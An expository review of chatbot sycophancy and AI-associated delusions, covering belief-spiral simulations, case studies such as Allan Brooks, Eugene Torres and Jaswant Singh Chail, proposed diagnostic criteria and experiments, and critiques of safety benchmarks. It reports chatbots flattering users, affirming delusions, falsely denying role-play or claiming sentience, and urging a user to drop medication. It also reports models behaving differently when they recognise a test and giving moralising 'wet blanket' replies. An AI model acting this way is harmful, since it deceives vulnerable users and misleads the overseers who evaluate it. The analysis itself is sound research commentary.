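The evidence on discovery is weaker. Batista and Griffiths predicted that confirming sequences would lead fewer people to the rule than contradicting ones, but the difference (8.4% versus 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The difference between the standard chatbot and the contradicting one was barely significant on a one-sided test. Contradiction may not have helped much because it can rule out one narrow guess while suggesting another. In the researchers' example, 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but fits "goes up by equal steps". The large difference was between the standard chatbot and the random sequences, a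 comparison the researchers describe as exploratory. So the experiment gives more support for showing people an unbiased sample of evidence than for having a chatbot contradict them.

The standard chatbot may have given confirming examples for reasons other than flattery. When Jhaveri and colleagues had 11 language models solve similar puzzles by themselves, the models also preferred tests that fitted their current guess. GPT-4o tried about four such tests for every one that contradicted its guess, and found the rule in 11% of games. A chatbot with this preference could give a user confirming examples without having learned to flatter, and training it to flatter less might not remove the preference. Batista and Griffiths accept that several causes are possible, including that the model takes a request for help as a request to verify the guess.

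### Does this happen to real users?

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on everyday decisions is the strongest evidence against applying these models directly to people. They cite both models as reasons for concern that chatbots push people towards extremes, but their sycophantic chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together.

The difference may lie in how much of the advice was new to people. In Chandra and colleagues' model, every reply is new evidence, so the tenth worrying headline counts as much as the first. But in a real conversation, the tenth reply may only repeat the first in different words, and a careful reasoner would give it no weight.

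However, Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations lasted about three minutes and included only four or five chatbot replies. Even the ideal trusting user needs 12 more supporting replies than opposing ones to reach 99%, so an experiment this short couldn't have produced a spiral. It also doesn't show what happens when someone returns to the same subject every night for a month.

Nobody knows how sycophantic the simulated chatbot should be to match real ones. Chandra and colleagues suggest that between 50% and 70% of replies from leading models are sycophantic, based on an earlier study of medical and mathematical questions. But Batista and Griffiths report that models in that earlier study switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Chandra and colleagues also chose the other settings, such as 3/5 and 2/5, because they seemed plausible, not because anyone had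 measured them. The simulations are good evidence that sycophancy can mislead a careful person, but their percentages don't estimate how many people it has misled.

A stubborn person who ignored everything a chatbot told them would be safer than the trusting ideal user described by Chandra and colleagues, though they would also learn less from an honest chatbot. The trusting user is therefore not an upper limit on how well people could resist being misled, although Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal users that way.

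### Later versions of the model

In Chandra and colleagues' model, nothing pulls the user back towards doubt between replies. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add such a pull. When the user has no initial leaning, her belief changes according to:

dH/dt = aH − r(e^H − e^−H)

H is the logarithm of the odds on the false belief, so zero means undecided. The first term is the push from agreement, where a combines how much the chatbot echoes the user with how much she likes flattery. The second term is her tendency to return to doubt, with strength r. If a is less than 2r, she always ends up undecided. If a is greater than 2r, even the smallest leaning grows until she is confident that the belief is true or that it is false. With r at 0.5 and a at 2, she settles at about 90% sure.

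In this model, strong, genuine outside evidence can bring the user back to the truth, but these settings are also illustrative. Liking flattery is much like wishing for a particular answer, so the equation describes Carla better than it describes a user with no stake in the answer.

In *Playing games with knowledge*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) also focus on what users want. They imagine two people who each tell a chatbot, "I think my neighbor is watching me." One wants to know whether it is true and the other wants agreement, but the chatbot can't tell which is which from that message. In their simulation, they added a monitor that pulled a user's belief 30% of the way back towards uncertainty when confidence rose too quickly. With this monitor, 0.8% of truth-seekers and 38.7% of validation-seekers became more than 90% sure of the falsehood.

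The researchers built much of this striking contrast into the simulation by having validation-seekers undo 60% of each correction. The monitor also changes the simulated user's belief directly, which no chatbot can do to a person. It is plausible that people reveal what they want by how they react to resistance, but testing this would require human participants.

Konigsberg also simulates a later ten-round conversation between the user and a friend who trusts her. If the chatbot had been fully sycophantic, the friend ended up 11.4 points less confident of the truth than if it had been impartial. Restricting the chatbot to true statements cut this gap to 1.6 points. Warning the user hardly helped the friend. When 80% of replies were sycophantic, the gap was 9.4 points if the user had been warned and 9.8 if she hadn't.

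Much of what Konigsberg calls contagion from warned users seems to be missing knowledge rather than spreading falsehood. A warned user who has stopped relying on the chatbot stays near 50%, so she has nothing to teach her friend, who would have learned the truth from someone with an honest source. This explanation is simpler than Konigsberg's, which is that a warned user sounds moderate, so her friend doesn't notice the bias. The friend in the model trusts everyone equally and never judges how anyone sounds.

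### From confident error to delusion

The trusting user has no illness and no wish to reach a particular answer, yet she can become almost certain of something false. So a record of a chatbot agreeing while someone grows more confident isn't enough to show that the person was ill, reasoning from a wish, or deluded. The trusting user's belief isn't a delusion, because good evidence would change her mind. If she switched to an impartial source after reaching 99%, she would be back at even odds after about 60 headlines on average. If she learned that the chatbot had been inventing evidence to agree with her, she should discard all of it and return to even odds at once. This makes her more like the participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments than like Ana.

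After a longer conversation, though, even a perfect reasoner could look immovable. With 50 more supporting replies than opposing ones, she would put the odds that she was right at about 640 million to one. A friend might then show her evidence 1,000 times more likely if she was wrong, and her odds would still be 640,000 to one. She would have adjusted her belief by the right amount, but the friend would see no change. To tell her apart from someone with a delusion, the friend would do better to question the source of her belief than to bring more evidence against it.

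Nielsen and Osler object that explanations based on sycophancy mostly concern particular beliefs. In their view, a chatbot's affirmation can also stabilise a whole way of experiencing the world, which a single number for the user's confidence can't represent. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, which leaves out symptoms such as spending excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawing from other people.

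The models also begin with a user who finds the false belief as likely as the true one. That is reasonable for a question she knows little about, but few people would start out thinking it as likely as not that the world was built to contain them. Someone who gave that idea a one-in-a-million chance would need 46 more supporting replies than opposing ones to become 99% sure. She would also state it only about once in a million messages, and the rest of the time a sycophantic chatbot would agree with her that it was nonsense. Something else has to make such an idea seem plausible first, which could be a strange experience, as when share prices began to feel meaningful to Ana, a strong wish, or a suggestion from the chatbot itself.

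## Telling the three apart in hard cases

Ana, Ben and Carla are invented examples, each designed to fit one process. A real person may bring an idea to a chatbot, hear a persuasive case for it, want it to be true and stop sleeping, all within two weeks. The six criteria in this table may help tell the processes apart in such cases. They are a new proposal based on the evidence on each process, and nobody has tested whether they sort real cases correctly.

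| Question | Chatbot-reinforced delusion | Persuasion | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who introduced the claim? | Either, but often the person | Usually the chatbot | Usually the person |
| Who fixed the direction of change? | Often nobody; each builds on the other's last message | The chatbot, or whoever instructed it | The person, through a wish |
| Can a trusted source change the belief? | Only a little, or not for long | Usually | Yes, once excuses run out |
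| What happens when the conversations stop or the chatbot disagrees? | The belief may carry on without support | The belief tends to fade or reverse | The person looks for support elsewhere |
| Do sleep, mood and daily functioning change? | Often | Rarely | Mostly through worry about what is at stake |
| Do other people share the belief? | Rarely | Often, if they heard the same case | Often, if they have the same wish |

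### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025. He came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the codes protecting banks and governments. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, according to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of a *New York Times* investigation.

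Brooks began by asking ChatGPT about pi and remarking that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that within 36 messages it was telling him that he had "pierced the veil". When Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time, ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics", proposed applying it to cryptography, and later claimed to have broken real codes with it. The vague idea therefore came from Brooks, but the alarming claim came from ChatGPT. Asking who introduced "the belief" would hide this difference, so we have to ask who introduced each claim.

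Sycophancy explains the first evening well, but the following weeks less well. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time ChatGPT assured him that it was. A chatbot that simply agreed with him would sometimes have agreed with his doubts. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, describes chatbots as "improv machines" that add to the story so far. By then the story was about a great discovery. Nobody had told ChatGPT to defend it, but it did so as firmly as Ben's chatbot defended the trading course.

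Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's safety tools on one of Brooks's ChatGPT conversations, which had more than 200 messages. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and flattered him by calling him unique in 91%. But counting agreement can't show whether ChatGPT was deferring to Brooks or sticking to the story, because the two differ only when he doubts the story.

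Brooks also had a motive to believe the chatbot's claims. He had always felt capable of more, and he texted a friend, "Give me my $1,000,000." But he asked 50 times whether he was wrong, which people reasoning only from a wish don't usually do. His mistake was to put most of these questions to the chatbot itself.

His older brother told him to snap out of it, and ChatGPT wrote him a long explanation of why his brother was mistaken. He then asked Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work, a leading question, and it answered that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory held up. About a week later, after dozens of experts had ignored his messages, he asked Gemini again in neutral terms, and it put the chance that he was right at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He spent half an hour passing each chatbot's replies to the other, and then stopped believing the theory.

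This counts against a delusion, because evidence from a source he trusted changed his mind. But it also shows how easily the third criterion can mislead. A friend who had seen only the talk with his brother, or only the first question to Gemini, would have concluded that no evidence could change his mind. The second answer came from a chatbot that had not seen the discussion, but when the *New York Times* gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude extracts from the middle of his conversation, both went along with the discovery.

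The fifth criterion suggests the opposite. Brooks skipped meals, slept badly, smoked more cannabis and peered through his curtains for a black van. The Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". The therapist Brooks started seeing in July didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Both may have been right about what they saw, because Vasan judged the transcript and the therapist met Brooks only after the belief had gone.

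Several of Brooks's friends came to share his belief, which would normally make a delusion less likely. However, they had formed it from his screenshots of the same chatbot, so they weren't an independent check. The best description may be that the chatbot persuaded Brooks of something nobody had planned for him to believe, that ambition made the belief attractive, and that he may have become manic during the process.

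### Eugene Torres and the false universe

Eugene Torres, the Manhattan accountant, himself raised the theory that we live in a simulation. According to *New York Times* text reposted in *AI: The psychodramas and the traumas*, ChatGPT replied that he had touched on "many people's private, unshakable intuitions" that reality felt "scripted or staged". It then told him he was one of the "Breakers", which it described as "souls seeded into false systems to wake them from within" (Ha, 2025, *Spiraling with ChatGPT*).

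Other people shared only part of Eugene Torres's belief. Many people discuss the simulation theory, and some find it plausible, but hardly anybody believes that Torres has a special role in ending the simulation. As with the churchgoer who finds orders from God in number plates, the personal part of the belief matters more than the part that others share.

ChatGPT also reportedly encouraged Torres to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and cut off his friends and family, and he did all of this. Lost sleep and social withdrawal usually suggest that someone is becoming ill, but in this case the chatbot's advice may have caused them. Stopping sleeping pills can cause insomnia, and ketamine can make the world feel unreal. A chatbot could therefore persuade someone to do things that make them ill, and the illness could then make the chatbot's claims feel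 true.

Gruber (2025) objects to the newspaper's opening claim that ChatGPT "distorted" Torres's sense of reality. He thinks the report has a lot of evidence that ChatGPT fed the delusions and none that it caused them. He is right that the order of events doesn't prove a cause, and Torres was already taking ketamine. But "fed" seems too weak if Torres changed his drug use because ChatGPT told him to.

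*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that Torres's delusion lifted after he asked ChatGPT follow-up questions. If so, the chatbot that had misled him also changed his mind. The same article describes Anthony Tan, a 26-year-old software developer in Toronto who also came to believe that he was living in a simulation. He stopped eating, doubted that the people around him were real, and spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward. The two men's beliefs were nearly identical, so it is hard to judge from the beliefs alone how ill either man was.

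### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. A judge later sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure psychiatric hospital.

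Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the massacre of Indians at Amritsar in 1919. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so Sarai introduced neither the plan nor the motive. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge concluded that mental illness didn't produce the idea of killing the Queen either, because Chail had it before he became psychotic, in September at the earliest. His psychosis then centred on what already preoccupied him. By Christmas he believed that avenging injustice was his life's purpose, that he was becoming a villain from the *Star Wars* films, and that he would join Sarai after death.

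Sarai was less consistent than a persuader with a fixed conclusion would have been. On 11 December it told him that his purpose was to live. On 22 December it reassured him that he could strike earlier than planned. On 24 December it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

Chail's case is also mixed on the fourth criterion. On 18 December he asked whether Sarai's love was only programming, and it replied that it was "a robot through and through". He still believed that they would be reunited. But he told the police that he gave himself up at the castle because he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live. If that is true, a chatbot's disagreement changed what he did without changing what he believed about the chatbot, which is a reason to assess beliefs and actions separately.

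His arrest ended the conversations, but in hospital he continued to experience Sarai as a presence. It disappeared only after he started an antipsychotic drug in March 2022. This is good evidence that the delusion no longer depended on the chatbot. He had also heard a female voice since childhood and believed that the voice and the app were the same person.

Even so, the experts disagreed. Two psychiatrists who had treated Chail thought he had been psychotic. Nigel Blackwood, who interviewed him for four hours on the prosecution's instructions, thought Chail had made up the figures for company, could control them, and knew that Sarai was software. Hilliard heard six days of psychiatric evidence and mostly agreed with the treating doctors. Chail's journal was a poor guide to his earlier thoughts because he had written in it that he would remove "the parts of me lying". A family member or a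 moderator at an AI company would have far less evidence than the court had.

### Can a delusion belong to a person and a chatbot together?

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) argues that Chail's delusion was distributed between him and Sarai, rather than being only in his head. She starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that a person's thinking can include the tools they use. In the standard example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps a museum's address in a notebook. The notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so it is arguably part of his memory. On Osler's view, the more someone uses, trusts and personalises a tool, the more it counts as part of their thinking.

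A notebook can store a plan, but a chatbot can also reply and make the plan feel like something another person accepts. Osler argues that Sarai was both a tool with which Chail developed his plans and an apparent companion who confirmed them. When he asked whether Sarai still loved him knowing that he was an assassin, it answered, "Absolutely I do."

The theory is useful when neither side held the belief at the start, as with Brooks's mathematics. It fits Chail less well. Otto can't find the museum without his notebook, but Chail still believed in Sarai for weeks after the police took him away from Replika. Osler could answer that the delusion was distributed while it was developing and later became Chail's own. But then "Sarai encouraged and elaborated his delusion" describes the case just as well and is easier to check. Brooks is a better example for her because his theory consisted largely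 of formulas and code that he couldn't assess without ChatGPT, and he had no theory left once he stopped trusting it.

Osler also speculates that Sarai may have helped turn Chail's delusion into action, because many people with delusions never act on them. The timing is evidence against a large effect. Chail had tried to join the army and the police partly to get closer to the royal family, and he had bought the crossbow three weeks before he met Sarai. The chatbot may still have strengthened his resolve, which Blackwood and one of the treating psychiatrists both thought possible, although they disagreed over the diagnosis. Chail said that Sarai also helped to stop him.

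### Someone who believes a chatbot is conscious

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 YouGov poll in which between 10% and 20% of American adults said they believe AI systems are already conscious. New York magazine's *Is ChatGPT Conscious?* (2025) reports that some scientists take the question seriously. A woman who thinks her chatbot has feelings therefore holds a contested opinion that millions of people share. If she sleeps well and sees her friends, there is little reason to suspect a delusion.

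The third criterion fails here, because no source can settle whether a chatbot is conscious, and refusing to change one's mind on an open question isn't a symptom. The chatbot's own statements can't settle it either. Sarai told Chail that it was a robot and, a day later, that its love was real. When Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was self-aware, it first said no, then added that with him it was "the closest thing to sentience I've ever been". A relative could instead ask the woman about something testable, such as whether the chatbot has singled her out from its other users, and see how she responds to the evidence.

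It also matters what she thinks follows from her belief. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man called James who was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across Brooks's story. A secret mission sounds more like a delusion than an opinion about consciousness does, but wanting to save the chatbot would be reasonable for someone who believed that a company was about to delete a conscious being. We would need to know whether James thought that anyone in his position should do the same or that he alone had been chosen, and what harm the attempt was doing him.

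### Someone absorbed in role-play

Suppose a man spends four hours every evening playing a starship captain with a chatbot. A researcher who read his messages might mark hundreds of them as delusional, although the man believes none of them. He might be short of sleep and neglecting his children, so he could meet the fifth criterion without any false belief. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that AI companies are morally responsible when engaging with such fictional worlds hurts someone, because the companies can monitor use and have some control over the chatbot after release.

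The obvious check is to ask him, outside the game, whether the ship exists. That check can fail if the chatbot stays in character when the user steps outside the game. Brooks had the right question on 13 May when he asked ChatGPT whether it was "stuck in some role-playing loop", but it answered, "No, I'm not role-playing." On 5 December Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin, and four days later Sarai asked how he felt about role-play. On an app that offers role-play, a confession and a line of dialogue can look the same. A developer could reduce the confusion by training the chatbot to drop character whenever a user seems to be asking sincerely whether something is real.

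### When one process leads to another

The answers can also change over time. Suppose Ben's chatbot persuades him in the first week that the trading course works. By the third week he has paid for the course and explains away every loss because he can't bear to have been fooled. By the sixth week he is sleeping three hours a night and thinks the market is replying to him. His belief began with persuasion, continued through motivated reasoning, and then became part of a manic episode. Seeing the full record of trades might have been enough to change his mind in the first week. In the third week he would also have needed a way to back down without humiliation, and by the sixth he needs a doctor.

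Something similar may have happened to Joe Alary, a man in his fifties from Toronto whom Milton describes. Inspired by the film *Her*, he wanted to build an AI companion. His chatbot convinced him that he was close to a grand theory of physics, and over five months he lost 60 pounds in weight and spent more than $25,000 on equipment. His therapist thought he sounded manic and called the police, who took him to a psychiatric ward. He refused mood stabilisers after the chatbot endorsed his doubts about them. He gave up the project only when programmers he had hired found meaningless code in his files. He held the belief through a hospital stay and then dropped it in response to evidence, so a single label would be wrong for part of the five months.

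It is therefore better to apply the criteria to each stage of a conversation than to the person. A clinician with a dated chat log could note when each claim first appeared, when the chatbot first endorsed it, and when the person's sleep began to change. The order of these events would rule out some explanations. For example, Chail already owned his crossbow when he began talking to Sarai, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea of buying it. The order alone wouldn't prove what caused what, however.

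### An experiment to separate the processes

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied chat logs from 19 people. They think a controlled experiment would give the best possible evidence of how chatbots affect delusions, but would be unethical. Using healthy volunteers and a harmless belief would avoid most of the danger. Like the six criteria, the design that follows is a new proposal.

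Researchers recruit 800 people with no history of psychosis or mania. For two weeks, each person watches a light that turns red or blue at random and spends 15 minutes a day discussing it with a chatbot. The researchers say only that the light may or may not follow a rule. They then vary three things at random:

- **Who proposes the rule.** Half the participants invent one. The chatbot gives each of the others a rule that somebody in the first half invented, so both halves consider the same rules.
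- **Whether the chatbot agrees.** It either supports the rule in every conversation or challenges it.
- **Whether correction follows.** After two weeks, half the participants go through the full record of the light with a researcher. The rest do so a week later, which shows how much belief fades without correction.

This makes eight groups of 100. Within each group, the researchers promise £50 to a random half of the participants if their rule turns out to be right, to give them a reason to want it to be true. Everyone receives the money at the end. Participants report their sleep and mood every day, and anyone who seems to be getting worse stops and sees a clinician.

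| Account | If the person proposed the rule | If the chatbot agrees | If correction follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Little difference | Belief rises with support and falls with challenge | Belief falls in nearly everyone |
| Motivated reasoning | Stronger belief | Support works better than challenge, above all with £50 at stake | People with £50 at stake give up less of their belief |
| Chatbot-reinforced delusion | Stronger belief if it fits an idea the person already had | Belief soars in a few people, whose sleep and mood also change | Those few explain the record away |

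People might prefer their own rule because they understand it better, so the £50 is the cleaner test of whether a wish affects belief. The design also can't distinguish someone the chatbot persuaded from a careful reasoner who trusted its examples too much. The researchers could separate the two by telling some participants that the chatbot was instructed to agree. A careful reasoner should then discount its support, even before seeing the record.

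The design is weakest as a test of delusion. Because the researchers exclude the people most at risk, they would probably see no delusions, and this wouldn't show that chatbots can't reinforce them. A separate trial could recruit patients with delusions who already use a chatbot heavily. A random half would switch to a version that doesn't endorse delusional claims, while the others kept their usual one, so nobody would hear more agreement than before. If chatbots help maintain delusions, conviction should fall faster in the patients who switched. Otherwise, the two groups should recover at about the same rate. The new version shouldn't argue with patients, since Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting delusions is often ineffective. The patients' doctors would also need the authority to take anyone off their usual chatbot if it was making them worse.

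## Measuring harm to individuals

The experiment with the coloured light is only a proposal, so anyone measuring the harm chatbots do has to rely on what they can observe now. They first need to decide what counts as harm. Epistemic harm is damage to a person's ability to form, check and correct beliefs. It has five parts, and Carla could suffer some of them without the others.

| Part | What it might look like in Carla | How a researcher could measure it |
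|---|---|---|
| False belief | She thinks her method predicts prices | Compare her predictions with what prices did |
| Excess confidence | She is 90% sure of each prediction, and 42 in 100 come true | Compare her stated confidence with her success rate |
| Lost evidence-responsiveness | A fair record of her failures hardly changes her mind | Ask how sure she is before and after she sees the record |
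| Dependence | She can't judge a trade without asking the chatbot | Have her judge some trades without it |
| Loss of people who would correct her | She no longer mentions trading to her sceptical friend | Ask who has disagreed with her in the past month |

A false belief is the easiest part to recognise but often the least serious, since everyone has some and many are easy to correct. The last three parts are worse because they stop people from correcting their other mistakes. They can also harm someone whose beliefs are all true. For example, a man who lets a chatbot settle every argument with his wife may have had good answers so far, but he would be unlikely to notice if an update made them worse.

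### Belief offloading

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define belief offloading as using an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. This dependence goes further than ordinary cognitive offloading, such as saving a phone number on a mobile, because a belief affects what people do and what else they conclude.

Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions for belief offloading. The AI's answer must be part of why the person adopted the belief, the person must reason from the belief or act on it, and the belief must keep shaping what they think and do after the conversation. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. Without the suggestion, the newcomer might have gone to the cheaper Aldi. Instead they keep shopping at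 Waitrose and gradually come to identify with a "posh" group.

Ben meets all three conditions if he keeps trading as the course taught him. Carla is harder to classify. The definition covers her use of the chatbot to maintain a belief, but she seems to fail the first condition because she already held that belief.

Offloading a belief isn't always harmful. Someone who learns from a chatbot that a doctor should check a changing mole, and acts on this for the rest of her life, has offloaded a belief and is better off. Guingrich and colleagues think chatbots differ from human informants because they generate and frame claims instead of passing on what someone believes, but good teachers also do a lot of framing.

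It matters more whether people can find out that their source is wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, argue that losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower someone who has GPS. That seems right, partly because a driver with a faulty GPS ends up in the wrong town and notices. A woman who relies on a chatbot's judgment that her sister is a narcissist may never get such a clear signal.

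### Testing what chatbots write

Most tests of chatbots observe only their replies. In August 2025, Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements suggesting symptoms of psychosis, such as suspicion or grandiosity, and 79 ordinary statements of similar length and wording. Blinded clinicians rated each of the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. *JAMA Psychiatry* published the results in March 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026), the odds of a less appropriate rating with the free version were 43 times as high for the psychotic statements as for the ordinary ones. With GPT-5 Auto, the paid default, they were nine times as high.

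If 2% of the replies to ordinary statements were less than appropriate, 43 times the odds would mean a rate of about 47%, which is 23 times as likely, not 43. The estimates are also imprecise. The preprint, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, gives a range of 18 to 113 for the free version and 4 to 21 for GPT-5 Auto. Even the low end of each range is bad. The test can detect a chatbot that handles possible psychosis badly, which was the fault in Ana's case, but not a persuasive chatbot, because the tester supplied every odd idea and stopped after one reply.

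In longer tests, researchers often use a script or a second AI model to keep the conversation going. Au Yeung and colleagues scripted the user's side of their 16 conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi K2 play a user who brought up conspiracies, signs of mania or their own physics theories. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Half went through the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied every message by hand, and half through the API, the direct connection that programmers use. Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back.

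Nearly all automated tests use the API, but API results did not reliably predict behaviour on the website. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website, though the difference was smaller. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, which was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. When the researchers retested one of the API versions two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. A benchmark score therefore needs the test date and the name of the product tested.

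Researchers can replay real conversations instead of inventing users. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave newer models each excerpt up to one of the person's messages and had another model grade the next reply. One of the graded groups of behaviours covered delusional content, including endorsing a delusion and claiming to be conscious. The original chatbots' replies scored 86.2% on this group, and GPT-5.4's scored 15.6%.

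That comparison exaggerates the improvement. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same messages, it scored only 50.3%. They had chosen these stretches of conversation because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. The rerun also lacked features of the original product, such as memory of earlier conversations, which may have lowered the score too. GPT-5.4 is still a large improvement over 50.3%, which is the fairer baseline. Other developers' models did worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.1% and a version of xAI's Grok at about 70%.

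Longer conversations also made the replies worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which replies failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers included 350 earlier messages. A test that stops after 20 messages could therefore miss much of the problem in a conversation as long as Allan Brooks's.

### Developers' own results

In October 2025 OpenAI gave three measures of how much an update to GPT-5 had improved its replies. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health rated the new version 92% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5, which means failures on this test fell by 89%. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that failures in real mental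 health conversations fell by 65%, and reports that experts found 39% fewer undesired replies from the new version than from GPT-4o.

These measures use different conversations and baselines, so they needn't match. OpenAI's choice of test cases may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a related set of tests as built around cases that its existing models handled badly. If OpenAI chose the 1,000 conversations the same way, the old model was bound to score poorly, as the original chatbots did in *DelusionEval*. The 65% figure is more relevant to users because it comes from real traffic.

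OpenAI has since made tests for delusions, psychosis and mania part of its safety review before each release, according to the *GPT-5.1 system card*. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging or moralising ones. Sonnet 5 was also more likely to remark that it was being tested. Anthropic found that this had only modest effects on its behaviour, but if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. In September Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1's results on a set of safety tests, some of them about user wellbeing, as mixed compared with Mythos 5's.

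### A bad reply is not a changed belief

All of these tests grade what the chatbot writes. A scripted or simulated user has no beliefs to change, and the people whose conversations Moore and colleagues replayed never saw the new replies. Even when a real person reads a reply that validates a delusion, the reply isn't evidence that the person's belief changed.

Suppose 100 people each tell a chatbot that their neighbours are spying on them, and it agrees with all of them. Forty were already certain and stay certain. Another 25 are writing a story or testing the chatbot. Twenty have doubts and become surer. The remaining 15 become less sure because such quick agreement makes them suspicious. A benchmark would record 100 failures, but only 20 people hold the belief more strongly than before. Some of those 20 might have become surer anyway, perhaps because of another sleepless night.

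A good reply may also change nothing, as when Sarai told Jaswant Singh Chail that it was a robot. To find a reply's effect, researchers would have to measure the person's belief before and after it, and compare people who received different replies. The experiments on sycophancy and attitudes did this for ordinary opinions, but not for delusions.

Benchmarks are still worth running because a failed test is a good reason to fix the chatbot, but the results can't be used to count how many people have been harmed.

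### What the conversations contain

Chat logs record how a person responds to a chatbot. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of the 19 came from a support group. An AI model checked the messages for 28 features. Chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs.

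The 37.5% figure is striking, but the study has no comparison group. Grand praise might distinguish a delusional spiral if chatbots give it in only 2% of their messages to people who stay well, but hardly if they give it in 30%. The researchers also left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, so the study can't show how often such conversations end badly. They say their features describe these 19 cases and can't be used to pick out delusional logs from others.

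The AI model's labels are also imperfect. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. The researchers also read all 133 messages the model had marked as expressing a user's violent thoughts, and confirmed 82 of them.

Mehta and colleagues used almost the same set of logs to study who was influencing whom. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, then built a statistical model to predict the next label from the earlier ones. Including the chatbot's earlier messages clearly improved predictions of the user's next label. The user had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded within about a turn, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. This fits Brooks's case, in which ChatGPT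 defended his supposed great discovery even when he doubted it.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction doesn't prove influence. Someone who is becoming manic might write stranger messages every hour whatever the chatbot replied, and its replies would become stranger too. The labels also describe what people wrote rather than what they believed. A user persuaded of something false and a user whose existing delusion grew stronger would both appear to be influenced by the chatbot, so this method can't distinguish persuasion from chatbot-reinforced delusion without information from outside the log.

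### Counting across millions of users

AI companies can search far more conversations than university researchers can. Sharma and colleagues, some at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate each one, so that nobody had to read private messages. One category was reality distortion potential, meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality. The models rated this potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140.

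The researchers call the distortion "potential" because a single conversation rarely shows what happened to the person afterwards. They also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They looked for these signs in moderate cases too, so the figure does not mean that about two thirds of the severe cases did real damage. They think 0.048% is probably too low, since people seldom return to a chatbot to report that it misled them.

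The category covers all three processes without separating them. A conversation counts as severe if Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information, and made-up information could mislead someone as healthy as Ben. The most common way of distorting reality was sycophantic agreement, and the most common subject was what other people think or feel. A man who asks every evening whether his former girlfriend still loves him, and is always told that she clearly does, is probably closer to Carla than to Ana.

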